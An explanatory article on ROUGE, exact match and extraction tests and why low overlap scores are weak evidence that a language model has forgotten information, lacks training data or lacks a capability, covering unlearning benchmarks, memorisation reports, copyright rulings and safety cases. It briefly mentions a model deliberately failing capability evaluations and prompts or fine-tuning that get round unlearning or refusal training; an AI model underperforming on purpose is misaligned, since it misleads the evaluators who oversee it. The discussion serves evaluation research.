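# Lexical overlap scores as evidence that a language model lacks knowledge or a capability

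## What do overlap scores count, and what is concluded from them?

Lexical overlap scores measure how much of one text reappears word for word in another by counting shared words or tokens. They include ROUGE, BLEU, exact match and tests of verbatim extraction. Researchers use them to compare a large language model's output with a reference text, such as the right answer to a question or a page of a book from the model's training data. A high score is fairly easy to interpret, because it means the model has reproduced much of the reference, but a low score has several possible causes. Researchers, developers and lawyers nonetheless cite low scores as evidence that a model has forgotten a fact, never stored it, was never trained on a text, or cannot carry out a task.

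Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE, the best-known overlap score, in 2004 to grade automatic summaries. It counted how many of the words in human-written summaries of an article also appeared in a program's summary of the same article. BLEU was used similarly for machine translation. ROUGE wasn't needed to test the summariser's knowledge, because the program was given the article. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly fifty papers that have since used ROUGE to check what information a model still retains.

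### From tokens to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine these probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of texts after the model's main training.

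To turn probabilities into an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt always gets the same answer. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, often from only the few dozen most likely tokens, so the same prompt can get different answers. Most evaluations use greedy decoding because it takes little compute and is repeatable, but its output doesn't show how probable the other tokens were. If a model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.40 and "Warsaw" 0.38, greedy decoding prints "Lisbon" every time.

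### Removing information from a trained model

Many of the low scores in dispute come from research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen information but keeps its other abilities. Developers want to do this for privacy, copyright and safety reasons. Deleting the documents and retraining from scratch would reliably remove the information, but Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning* that this is too expensive to do in response to deletion requests, so developers try to alter the finished model instead.

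An unlearning experiment splits the training data into a forget set, whose influence the researchers want to remove, and a retain set, whose influence they want to keep. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses three models: the full model, trained on both sets; the unlearned model, which is the full model after unlearning; and the retain model, trained only on the retain set. The retain model is the standard against which the other two are compared. If unlearning has worked perfectly, the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from the retain model.

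No one can build that standard for a commercial model, because it would mean repeating the whole training run. Researchers therefore often use TOFU, a benchmark that Pratyush Maini and colleagues published in 2024. It has 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher fine-tunes a small model on all of them, then tries to remove what it learned about some of them, commonly a tenth (400 question-and-answer pairs). Since the authors do not exist, the model cannot have read about them anywhere else. The retain model is a second copy fine-tuned on only the remaining nine tenths, which takes little compute.

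How a method removes information affects what an overlap score can show about the removal. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, trains the model to give the forget set's text a lower probability. Another method fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Both change the model's wording, which is what an overlap score measures. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" will get a very low overlap score even if nothing else inside it has changed.

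### Counting words in a free answer

ROUGE and exact match grade an answer that the model writes freely: the evaluator supplies the question, and the model produces everything after it.

ROUGE-N compares runs of $N$ consecutive words, called n-grams. For each n-gram $g$, let $c_r(g)$ be the number of times it occurs in the reference and $c_o(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the model's output. The recall version of the score is

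$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(c_r(g),\, c_o(g)\big)}{\sum_g c_r(g)}$$

The numerator counts the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. The minimum stops an output from earning credit by repeating one word over and over. The denominator is the total number of n-grams in the reference.

ROUGE-L drops the fixed length. It looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Write $\text{LCS}$ for the length of that sequence, $|r|$ for the number of words in the reference and $|o|$ for the number in the output. Then

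$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{|r|}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{|o|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference that the model reproduced. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's words that belong to the match, and $F_1$ combines the two. Unlearning papers often report recall on a greedily decoded answer; *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports it as "Forget ROUGE". Extra words in the answer do not lower recall.

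Exact match is 1 if the output equals the reference after normalisation and 0 otherwise. Normalisation usually means converting both texts to lower case and removing punctuation.

Take a reference of eight words: "The author was born in Warsaw in 1867". The table gives the scores of six possible answers.

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
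| The author was born in Lisbon in 1902 | no | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The author was born in Lisbon or Warsaw in 1867 or 1902 | hedged | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| In 1867, in Warsaw, the author was born | yes | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Warsaw, 1867 | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Poland's capital, five years before 1872 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know | no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Lisbon answer gets both facts wrong but has a ROUGE-L recall of 0.75, because it shares six of the reference's eight words ("The author was born in" and the later "in"). An answer with only the two words that answer the question scores 0.25. The answer about Poland's capital gets both facts right and scores 0, the same as a refusal.

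Models rarely talk about Poland's capital and the year 1872 when asked for a birthplace, but the problem at the top of the table is common. Qiu and colleagues reprint a TOFU question that asks for the name of an author from Santiago, Chile, who writes true crime. The reference answer has 23 words by a simple count, of which two, "Jaime Vasquez", are the name. Much of the rest repeats the question. A model that copied the reference answer but used somebody else's name would have a ROUGE-L recall of 21/23, or 0.91, while a model that gave only the correct name would get 2/23, or 0.09.

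Qiu and colleagues attribute the problem to ROUGE weighting all words equally, so that "the" counts as much as a name. Dorna and colleagues warn that on TOFU's wordy answers, ROUGE recall may reflect the sentence template rather than the content. This risk is smaller in MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, because many of its reference answers are a single word. The meaning of a ROUGE score of 0.3 therefore depends on how much filler the reference contains.

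### Feeding the model the true text

Exact memorisation works differently. The evaluator does not let the model write. At each position of the reference answer the evaluator supplies the question together with the true text up to that point, and checks whether the model's most probable next token is the true one. Then the evaluator moves on one token and supplies the true text again, whatever the model would have chosen. The usual name for this is teacher forcing. For a question $x$ and a reference answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

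$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t\Big\}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the true answer before position $t$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. (In the literature "EM" can also mean exact match. The two have little in common.)

In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) give an example using nine tokens from a TOFU answer about an author's parents, a florist and a game developer. The original model predicts all nine, so its exact memorisation is 1. After unlearning, it misses "florist", "game" and "developer", which contain every fact in the answer, but it still predicts the other six tokens and scores 6/9, about 0.67.

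They propose a baseline for matches that require no knowledge of the text, which is how often the model's predictions would match a token drawn at random from the forget set. On TOFU, this baseline is about 0.01. That is surely too low for a model that never saw the text, because drawing tokens at random ignores context. Any fluent model will predict "in" after "The author was born" without having read about the author. Where a retain model exists, its score is a better baseline.

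Extraction strength also supplies true text, but only at the beginning. The evaluator finds the smallest number $k$ of opening answer tokens after which the model completes the rest exactly under greedy decoding, and computes

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

The score is 1 if the model produces the whole answer from the question alone ($k = 0$), and 0 if it must be given the entire answer ($k = T$).

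Exact memorisation and extraction strength can disagree sharply. For example, two models might each get one token wrong in the Warsaw sentence, counting each word as a token. The first opens with "She" instead of "The" and predicts everything after that correctly. The second predicts everything correctly up to the final word, then puts 1868. Exact memorisation is 7/8 for both. The first model's extraction strength is also 7/8, because it completes the sentence exactly once it is given the first word. The second model has the right city and is one year out, but its extraction strength is 0 because it gets the year wrong even when given every word before it.

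A low extraction strength therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports the score as a surrogate and bases its main evaluation on a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct in meaning. On a small Llama model trained on TOFU, two unlearning methods lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.706 to 0.047 and 0.035, so they appear about equally effective. On the paper's measure of forgetting, which is 0 for the untreated model, the same methods scored 40.9 and 84.4.

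Discoverable extraction applies the idea to long passages and is the standard test of whether a model has memorised a text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The tester takes a sequence of training text, usually 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, and lets it continue by greedy decoding. The test succeeds only if all of the next 50 tokens match the true suffix. It suits models that simply continue a text better than chatbots, which tend to reply to the passage. A later version computes the probability that the model produces the suffix under sampling.

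Extraction strength and discoverable extraction both give the model the true beginning of a text and require it to reproduce the continuation exactly. With greedy decoding, the result is the same whether the model continues from its own output or the evaluator supplies the true text at each step. The preceding text is identical in both cases until the model's first wrong choice, and that choice fails the test either way.

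ROUGE and exact memorisation can give very different scores for the same model, because ROUGE scores the model's free answer while exact memorisation tests each word after supplying the correct words before it. Suppose an unlearned model has learned to begin with "I don't know" and has otherwise changed very little. Its free answer has a ROUGE-L recall of 0. Its exact memorisation may still be close to 1, because the evaluator supplies "The author was born in", and "Warsaw" remains the most probable next word. Supplying the correct words can also inflate a model's score. A model may fail to predict "Warsaw" and then predict "1867" only because the evaluator has by then given it the city.

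### Four conclusions from one number

A low score could support four different conclusions, and papers often move from one to the next without saying so.

The output claim is that a model will not print a given text under stated conditions of use. It is the claim closest to what the scores measure. Inferring it from a low score requires assuming that the test prompts and decoding settings resemble those of real users, and that the score would register any copying that matters. Greedy decoding on one prompt is poor evidence about a service that samples its outputs and has millions of users, and exact matching misses a page copied with one word changed. A tester can fix both problems by using more prompts and a score that tolerates small changes, and the output claim is enough for some purposes.

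The knowledge claim is stronger. It is that the weights no longer hold the information in a recoverable form. Inferring this from a low score requires assuming that a model which held the information would have produced it in response to this prompt, and would have used the reference's words. The first assumption can fail when a model answers "I don't know", and the second fails in the example of Poland's capital. Dorna and colleagues observe that models often fail to state facts that their parameters still encode. Cooper and colleagues define extraction as reconstructing training text in a model's output, and memorisation as the possibility that someone could reconstruct it by examining the model through any means. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) says that an evaluation should measure how much of the targeted knowledge stays in the parameters,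 and warns that metrics which overstate unlearning make practitioners overconfident.

The training claim has two forms. The first is the historical claim that a given text was not in the training data. A low score supports this only if models generally reproduce the text they train on, which they don't. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models that Meta is known to have trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. For many of those books, they could not extract any distinctive text from the models.

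If the training claim is about behaviour, it means that the model now acts as if it had never been trained on the text. Testing that requires a comparison with the retain model, and a low score may not be the right result. A retain model that has learned TOFU's style from other authors would probably answer the birthplace question with the usual sentence and an invented city and year, for a ROUGE-L recall of around 0.75. An unlearned model that scores 0 on the same question behaves quite unlike a model that was never trained on the author, and anyone who compared the two could tell that it had been altered.

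The capability claim is that a model cannot perform a task even when someone makes a serious effort to get it to. Inferring this from a low overlap score requires assuming that success at the task would show up as words shared with one reference, and that the evaluator's prompt counted as a serious effort. The first assumption is false for most interesting tasks. Two programs can sort the same list with hardly a line in common. A model may be able to answer every question about a chemistry textbook passage that it cannot recite. It may also recite a passage perfectly but be unable to use the information in it.

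If a model's weights do not hold a long text, the model will not print it unless someone puts the text in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. But a model's failure to print a text does not show that its weights lack it, because a filter can block a text that they hold in full. A model can also train on a book without keeping anything distinctive from it, or hold a passage from a book it did not train on because the passage appears elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues make this last point about the "careless people" sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, which blogs and essays quote so often that extracting it does not show where the model learned it.

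### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model can produce a text if at least one prompt leads it to do so, so a single success shows that it can. Saying that it cannot produce the text means that no prompt would work, and a single failure tests only one prompt. This asymmetry follows from the meaning of "can", so it applies to people too. Someone's silence tells us very little about whether they can speak Polish, although one fluent sentence would show that they can.

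A success is evidence of knowledge or a capability only if it is unlikely to be luck. Reproducing a long passage meets this condition. Even a model that gave each of 50 tokens a 90 per cent chance would sample all 50 correctly only about once in 200 attempts, and the chance is far lower for text the model has not memorised. As a control, Cooper and colleagues tested five models on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in spring 2025, after all the models had been released. Using prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens, they extracted only boilerplate, such as the copyright notice. Short answers are easier to get right by luck. Blind guessing on a question with four options succeeds a quarter of the time, so one right answer does not show that the model knew it.

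A failure still counts for something. How much depends on how often a model that does hold the information would fail the same test:

$$\frac{P(\text{holds} \mid \text{low})}{P(\text{lacks} \mid \text{low})} = \frac{P(\text{holds})}{P(\text{lacks})} \times \frac{P(\text{low} \mid \text{holds})}{P(\text{low} \mid \text{lacks})}$$

A low score is strong evidence that a model lacks the information if models that have it nearly always pass. If models that have it often fail, the last fraction is close to 1, and a low score is weak evidence.

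Similarly, failing to extract a text from a model is only weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. Cooper and colleagues head one of their appendices "Absence of extraction does not imply anything about membership", where membership means that a text was in the training data. Taken strictly, this is slightly too strong. Suppose a tester can extract text from 10 in every 100 books a model trained on, and from no others. If there was an even chance that a book was in the training data, a failed extraction lowers that chance to 0.45/0.95, or 47 per cent. This change is far too small for a court or a regulator to rely on. For a failure to be substantial evidence, the tester has to show that the same method succeeds on comparable models known to hold the information.

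### When only one string is right

Much of the criticism of ROUGE does not apply to exact match when only one string can be correct, as with a telephone number, a password or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The same is true of a poem when the test is whether the model will recite it word for word. Qiu and colleagues likewise recommend verbatim matching for short or categorical answers. As a counterexample, they give the prompt "Tom likes to eat", which a model could complete with "apples", "hamburgers" or "at midnight". Accepting only one of these would test whether the model guessed the sentence the tester had in mind.

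Many answers that look unique can be written in several ways. A date can be "8 March" or "March 8", and a year can appear in figures or in words. Normalisation removes a few of these differences, and specifying the format in the prompt removes more. Answers can also differ in their level of detail. If the reference is "born in London", the answer "born in the UK" is true but less precise, which a score of 0 does not show.

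When only one string is correct, exact match avoids the problem of correct answers that are worded differently, but a score of 0 still does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. For example, a model asked for a telephone number it has memorised may reply that it does not share personal details. The score is correctly 0, but the number may still be in the weights.

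## Where are low overlap scores offered as evidence of safety?

Unlearning researchers, model developers and defendants in copyright cases all cite low overlap scores as favorable evidence, mostly for different claims. A score of 0 may satisfy a company that only wants its chatbot to stop leaking telephone numbers. But if someone asked the company to delete their number and it is still in the weights, the company has not done what they asked.

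### Unlearning benchmarks

Most unlearning papers aim to show that information has been removed from the model's weights, which is the knowledge claim. Their benchmarks vary widely in how much they rely on ROUGE.

TOFU gives ROUGE a fairly small role. For each question, it computes the ROUGE-L recall of the model's answer, the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and a "truth ratio", which compares the probabilities of several wrong answers with that of a reworded correct one. Its main measure of forgetting uses only the truth ratio. This measure is the p-value of a test of whether the unlearned model's truth ratios could have come from the same distribution as the retain model's. A high value means the test does not detect a difference between the two models, which is evidence for the training claim about behaviour. ROUGE goes into a separate utility score, which measures whether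 the model can still answer the questions it is supposed to answer. Later papers often report ROUGE on the forget set as a measure of forgetting and treat lower values as better.

MUSE, which covers news articles and the Harry Potter books, relies more on ROUGE. A researcher gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and computes ROUGE between its continuation and the real one. MUSE calls this verbatim memorisation, and a low score is evidence for the output claim. The researcher also asks questions about the same material and computes ROUGE between the model's answers and the reference answers. MUSE calls this knowledge memorisation, and here a low score is offered as evidence for the much bigger claim that the model lacks the knowledge.

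In RWKU, another benchmark from 2024, researchers must remove what a model knows about 200 famous people without being given any of the text it learned from. The benchmark tests the result with fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and prompts designed to get round the unlearning. These are more varied than TOFU's questions, but RWKU scores them all with ROUGE-L recall.

*Who's Harry Potter*, unlike the other examples here, used no overlap score. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books. They judged the result by having GPT-4 grade the model's completions and by looking at the probabilities of particular next words. Other researchers later adopted the task and added overlap scores, which measured how closely a model's continuation of a Potter passage matched the book.

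Papers from 2026, including *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, still report ROUGE on the forget set. Researchers probably keep using it partly because they have to compare new methods with old ones, whose results are in ROUGE. It also takes almost no compute, while a judge model has to be run on every answer and makes mistakes of its own.

### Fifty tokens of training data

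Developers who publish memorisation rates usually want to make a claim about a new model's output, that it rarely reproduces training data, rather than show that they have removed anything from the model. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemma team describes running the 50-token discoverable extraction test on a large sample of training texts, spread evenly across sources. Besides exact matches, the team counted a text as approximately memorised if the model's continuation was within a 10 per cent edit distance of the true text, meaning that five or fewer token insertions, deletions or substitutions would make them identical. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 uses the same test and 10 per cent rule.

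The Gemma 3 models memorised long texts at a much lower rate than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. But approximate memorisation was on average about 24 times as common as exact memorisation, so counting only exact matches would have missed about 96 per cent of the passages that the looser rule caught. Some of those extra passages are probably text that any fluent model could nearly complete, such as a standard licence notice with a different year, so the ratio probably overstates how much copying an exact-match test misses.

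In a footnote, the team declines to state or imply that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. It prefers to say that a model memorises attributes of the data and can, in certain cases, statistically generate it. The team thus limits its claim to the model's output and avoids making one about its knowledge. The distinction matters in copyright law, where a developer may be liable for a copy inside the model even if no user ever sees it.

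The team also ran the memorised outputs through a Google service that flags potential personal information, and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, because the service is designed to flag too much rather than too little. But the team searched only outputs already counted as memorised, so they would have missed somebody's real address in the middle of an otherwise new paragraph.

Google no longer gives a memorisation rate in every report. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) omits it. Google writes that it filtered the training data to reduce the risk of recitation, but does not report a test of whether the filtering worked. Outsiders cannot properly repeat the earlier test because it requires a random sample of the training data, which Google has not published.

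### VaultGemma's zero

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, and reported detecting no memorisation in it. Google had good reason to expect a low rate, because it had trained the model with differential privacy.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

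$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were both 0, adding or removing a record would make no difference. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) reports an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The team capped how far each training example could push the weights in one step, then added random noise. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, anything the finished model does is at most about 7.4 times as likely with a given record in the data as without it, plus a chance of one in nine billion. Suppose only one record contains a particular random 20-digit number. A model trained without that record would have almost no chance of printing the number, and under this bound a model trained with it would still have almost no chance.

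This is the training claim about behaviour, supported here by a proof instead of a score. However, the guarantee applies to one record at a time. In VaultGemma a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and two copies of the same sequence count as two records. The training mix could include one document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three, and popular text also appears on many different web pages. For $k$ copies the factor grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is about 22,000 for five copies and makes the guarantee very weak.

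Sinha and colleagues then ran the 50-token test on about one million training texts and found neither exact nor approximate memorisation. The same test had detected some memorisation in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy, so it can find memorisation when it is there.

How much does zero in a million rule out? Suppose the model has memorised a share $p$ of texts. The chance that $n$ independent random draws all miss them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

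$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With a million draws, the researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the model has memorised fewer than about 3 texts in a million. But the dataset's 13 trillion tokens would divide into 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, and 3 in a million of those is 390,000 passages.

The bound also holds only for texts drawn in the same way as the sample. If one text in 100,000 belongs to some unusual type, and the model reproduces a tenth of the texts of that type, a million random draws would include about ten of them and produce one hit on average. More than a third of the time, they would produce none. A random sample is therefore a good way to estimate how often a model reproduces typical training text, but a poor way to detect a kind of text that it reproduces often.

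Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for such a kind in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026). They used an existing benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage appears in the Pile at least five times, and its first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. The benchmark leaves out passages whose second half merely repeats itself or already appears in the first half. After converting the passages to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460 left. Using greedy decoding, VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of these exactly (about 1,100 passages) and 12.7 per cent to within the 10 per cent edit distance.

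| Model | Parameters | Exact, one try | Within 10%, one try | Exact, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma (first version) | 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

For the last column, they sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the closest. They also lengthened the required continuation from 50 tokens to 75, and VaultGemma still completed 4.3 per cent of the passages exactly.

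VaultGemma's exact rate is about 30 per cent below Gemma 2's. Diwan and colleagues attribute the gap to differential privacy, but some of it may have other causes. Gemma 2 is twice the size, and larger models memorise more. VaultGemma is also much weaker than other models of its size. It scored 11 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 40 per cent. A model that has learned less overall will presumably also reproduce less of its training text.

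It is also unclear how much of the 7.6 per cent is memorisation. VaultGemma did not train on the Pile itself, and its training data are private, so nobody outside Google can check which of the passages were in them. In one case the prompt contained the first half of a cryptographic hash and VaultGemma supplied the second half. A hash is effectively a random string, so the model must have learned it in training. Other passages may be easier to guess, because a lot of heavily repeated text is boilerplate. Testing a model known never to have seen the passages would have shown how many are guessable, but all four models in the comparison trained on large amounts of web text.

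The benchmark keeps only passages that a model can produce from some prompt, so 7.6 per cent is not the rate for repeated text in general either. This selection helps to reconcile the two results. If VaultGemma comes within 10 per cent on 12.7 per cent of passages like these, then Google's bound of 3 in a million implies that such passages make up less than about 1 in 42,000 of the texts it sampled. That is believable because the passages are so heavily selected, especially as Google had filtered its data to reduce recitation.

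Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 short prompts such as "You can reach Mark at phone number:", and in two cases the answer matched a real person's public details. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that none of this contradicts the privacy guarantee. Sinha and colleagues wrote only that they were unable to detect memorisation, and their result of zero does not show that VaultGemma has memorised nothing.

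### Fifty words in California, nine songs in Munich

Copyright cases have produced the most consequential low scores so far. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (June 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a suit by thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz. Both sides agreed that Meta had downloaded the plaintiffs' books from pirate libraries and used them to train Llama. The court had to decide whether this was fair use, a defence in US copyright law that depends heavily on whether the copying harms the market for the original.

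Experts for both sides tested whether Llama would reproduce the plaintiffs' books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model regurgitate its training data, and could not get more than 50 tokens of the books from any version of Llama. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60 per cent of tests on the version most prone to regurgitation, but testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

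Judge Vince Chhabria used these results in three ways. They helped him reject the argument that Llama merely repackaged the books. He also gave less weight to Meta's copying of the books in full, because Llama could reproduce so little of them. Most importantly, he used the results to reject the claim that people would read the books through Llama instead of buying them. For comparison, he cited the Google Books case, in which an appeals court had accepted a search tool that could show users as much as 16 per cent of a book in snippets. Meta won summary judgment on the training issue, but the judge also wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission will often be illegal, and that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments.

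The output claim was the right one for this purpose, because two sentences printed by a chatbot are no substitute for a novel, whatever the weights may hold. The court did not need the knowledge claim, and it could not have made the training claim because Meta had admitted the training.

Still, the opinion goes slightly further than the tests. According to the evidence, neither expert had obtained more than 50 tokens, but in discussing Meta's purpose the judge writes that Llama "will not produce more than 50 words" of any of the books. Fifty tokens is the length of the continuation in the standard extraction test. If the experts' tests stopped there, they could not have found longer passages. Meta had also post-trained Llama not to output such text, and anyone who downloads the model can try to undo that. Results for these books also do not carry over to others. Cooper and colleagues extracted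 nearly the whole of the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B.

The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, states the finding even more strongly, saying the court noted that Llama "did not regurgitate any works". That sentence leaves out that the plaintiffs' expert had obtained 50 tokens at a time in most of the tests.

Five months later, a German court considered the opposite kind of evidence, a high overlap. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in large part when prompted. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to PwC's summary, *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the model's outputs and decided that they were too long and complex to match by chance. It concluded that the model's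 parameters held the lyrics in a reproducible form, which made the model a copy in the legal sense. Here a high overlap score supported both the claim that the model knew the lyrics and the claim that they had been in its training data.

The judgment is not final, because OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The appeal was still open at the end of July 2026, when the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that GEMA had also largely won a case against the AI music company Suno. That ruling, which is not final either, came from the same regional court that ruled against OpenAI. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges again held that the model copies the songs, and compared it to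 a JPEG or MP3 file. The EU's Court of Justice may settle the point. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges in the OpenAI case referred to a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, that raises some of the same questions.

The California and Munich rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The California court asked whether a model's outputs could replace a book, while the Munich court asked whether a model's weights contained a lyric. The Munich court also had evidence that the model reproduced the lyrics, whereas the California court had no such evidence for the books.

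Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that no US court has yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of what it has memorised. An English court decided in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image model was not. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, an outcome they both call unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Meta in the Kadrey case, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

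Failed extraction is currently weak evidence about what a model's weights hold. If Lemley and Cooper are right, under a functional rule it would be nearly enough to establish that there is legally no copy, even if the weights encode the whole text. The outcome would then depend heavily on what "straightforward" means and on how hard the expert tried to extract the text. They also note that commercial products may filter their outputs, so testing the product and testing the model could give different results.

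Courts may not be well placed to judge such tests. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that people who cite extraction research in litigation do not always check whether the evidence comes from a valid procedure or whether it fully supports their claims.

### Dangerous capabilities

Overlap scores are rare in assessments of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because of what those assessments require.

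A developer may support a decision to release a model with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm in question, even without safeguards. The evaluator needs a specific account of how the harm would come about and a set of tasks that a model would have to complete to cause it. The evaluator must then try to elicit the capability from a version of the model that does not refuse, using good prompts, useful tools, many attempts and often fine-tuning. The model has to fail by a wide enough margin to allow for people finding better techniques after release. The evaluator also needs some reason to think that the model is not failing on purpose.

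ROUGE would help score almost none of these tasks, because word overlap with a single reference rarely indicates success. Evaluators therefore tend to rely on expert graders, automatic checks of whether a program works, and multiple-choice questions.

The Gemma 3 team used multiple-choice questions to test knowledge relevant to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a similar closed-ended test for chemical hazards. It concluded that the models' knowledge in these areas was low. Marking such questions is a form of exact match that avoids penalizing correct answers for their wording. But a low mark on a fixed set of questions is far from enough for an inability argument, because it does not show what the model could do after fine-tuning or with the right documents in its prompt. The team did not present the results as an inability argument, and described its safety evaluations for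 Gemma 3 as deliberately streamlined.

The Gemma 4 team ran its safety tests without filters to see the model's own behaviour. This removes one reason a capable model might appear harmless. However, the team reports how often the model broke content policies, and a model that rarely breaks them may have the capability to do so but refuse to use it.

Overlap scores could still be used indirectly to argue that a model lacks a capability, if a developer trained the model to unlearn hazardous material and offered a low ROUGE score as proof that the material was gone. WMDP, the best-known benchmark for this kind of unlearning, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it does not call for overlap scoring.

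## How often do overlap scores misjudge a single answer?

In the Warsaw example, overlap scores were wrong in both directions. On a forget set, low scores for correct answers make unlearning look more complete than it is, while high scores for wrong answers make it look less complete. The two errors can partly cancel in an average, so a believable average does not show that the individual grades were right.

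The error rate depends heavily on the form of the answers, so no single rate applies generally. With short references, a wrong answer has few filler words to match, but a small difference in format can lower a correct answer's score from 1 to 0.

### Paris, Marseille and 360 human verdicts

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) scores three answers against the reference "The capital of France is Paris", and the only wrong answer gets the highest ROUGE-L score. "The capital of France is Marseille" gets 0.83, while the correct answers "Paris is the capital of France" and "Of France, Paris is the capital" get 0.50 and 0.17.

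Some of this comes from how the software matches words. The scores are consistent with a program that treats "Of" and "of" as different words, and "France" with a comma as different from "France" without one. Converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation would raise the scores of the two correct answers to 0.67 and 0.50. The Marseille answer would still score highest, but two papers that process text differently could report quite different ROUGE-L scores for identical answers.

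Singh and colleagues also tested ROUGE-L on real outputs. They wrote 100 questions about lesser-known historical events, such as the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials, and used several methods to make a Llama model forget the answers. Six people assessed 360 of the models' responses. ROUGE-L scores agreed poorly with the human verdicts, while verdicts from a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with them almost perfectly.

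Overlap scores can misjudge correct answers even in this dataset, where the references are names, dates and places rather than long templates. One question asks how many seconds into its flight the shuttle Challenger broke apart, and the reference is "73s". The answer "73 seconds" shares no word with it and scores 0. Another reference is "United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS)", and the answer "UNCLOS" matches at most one of its ten words.

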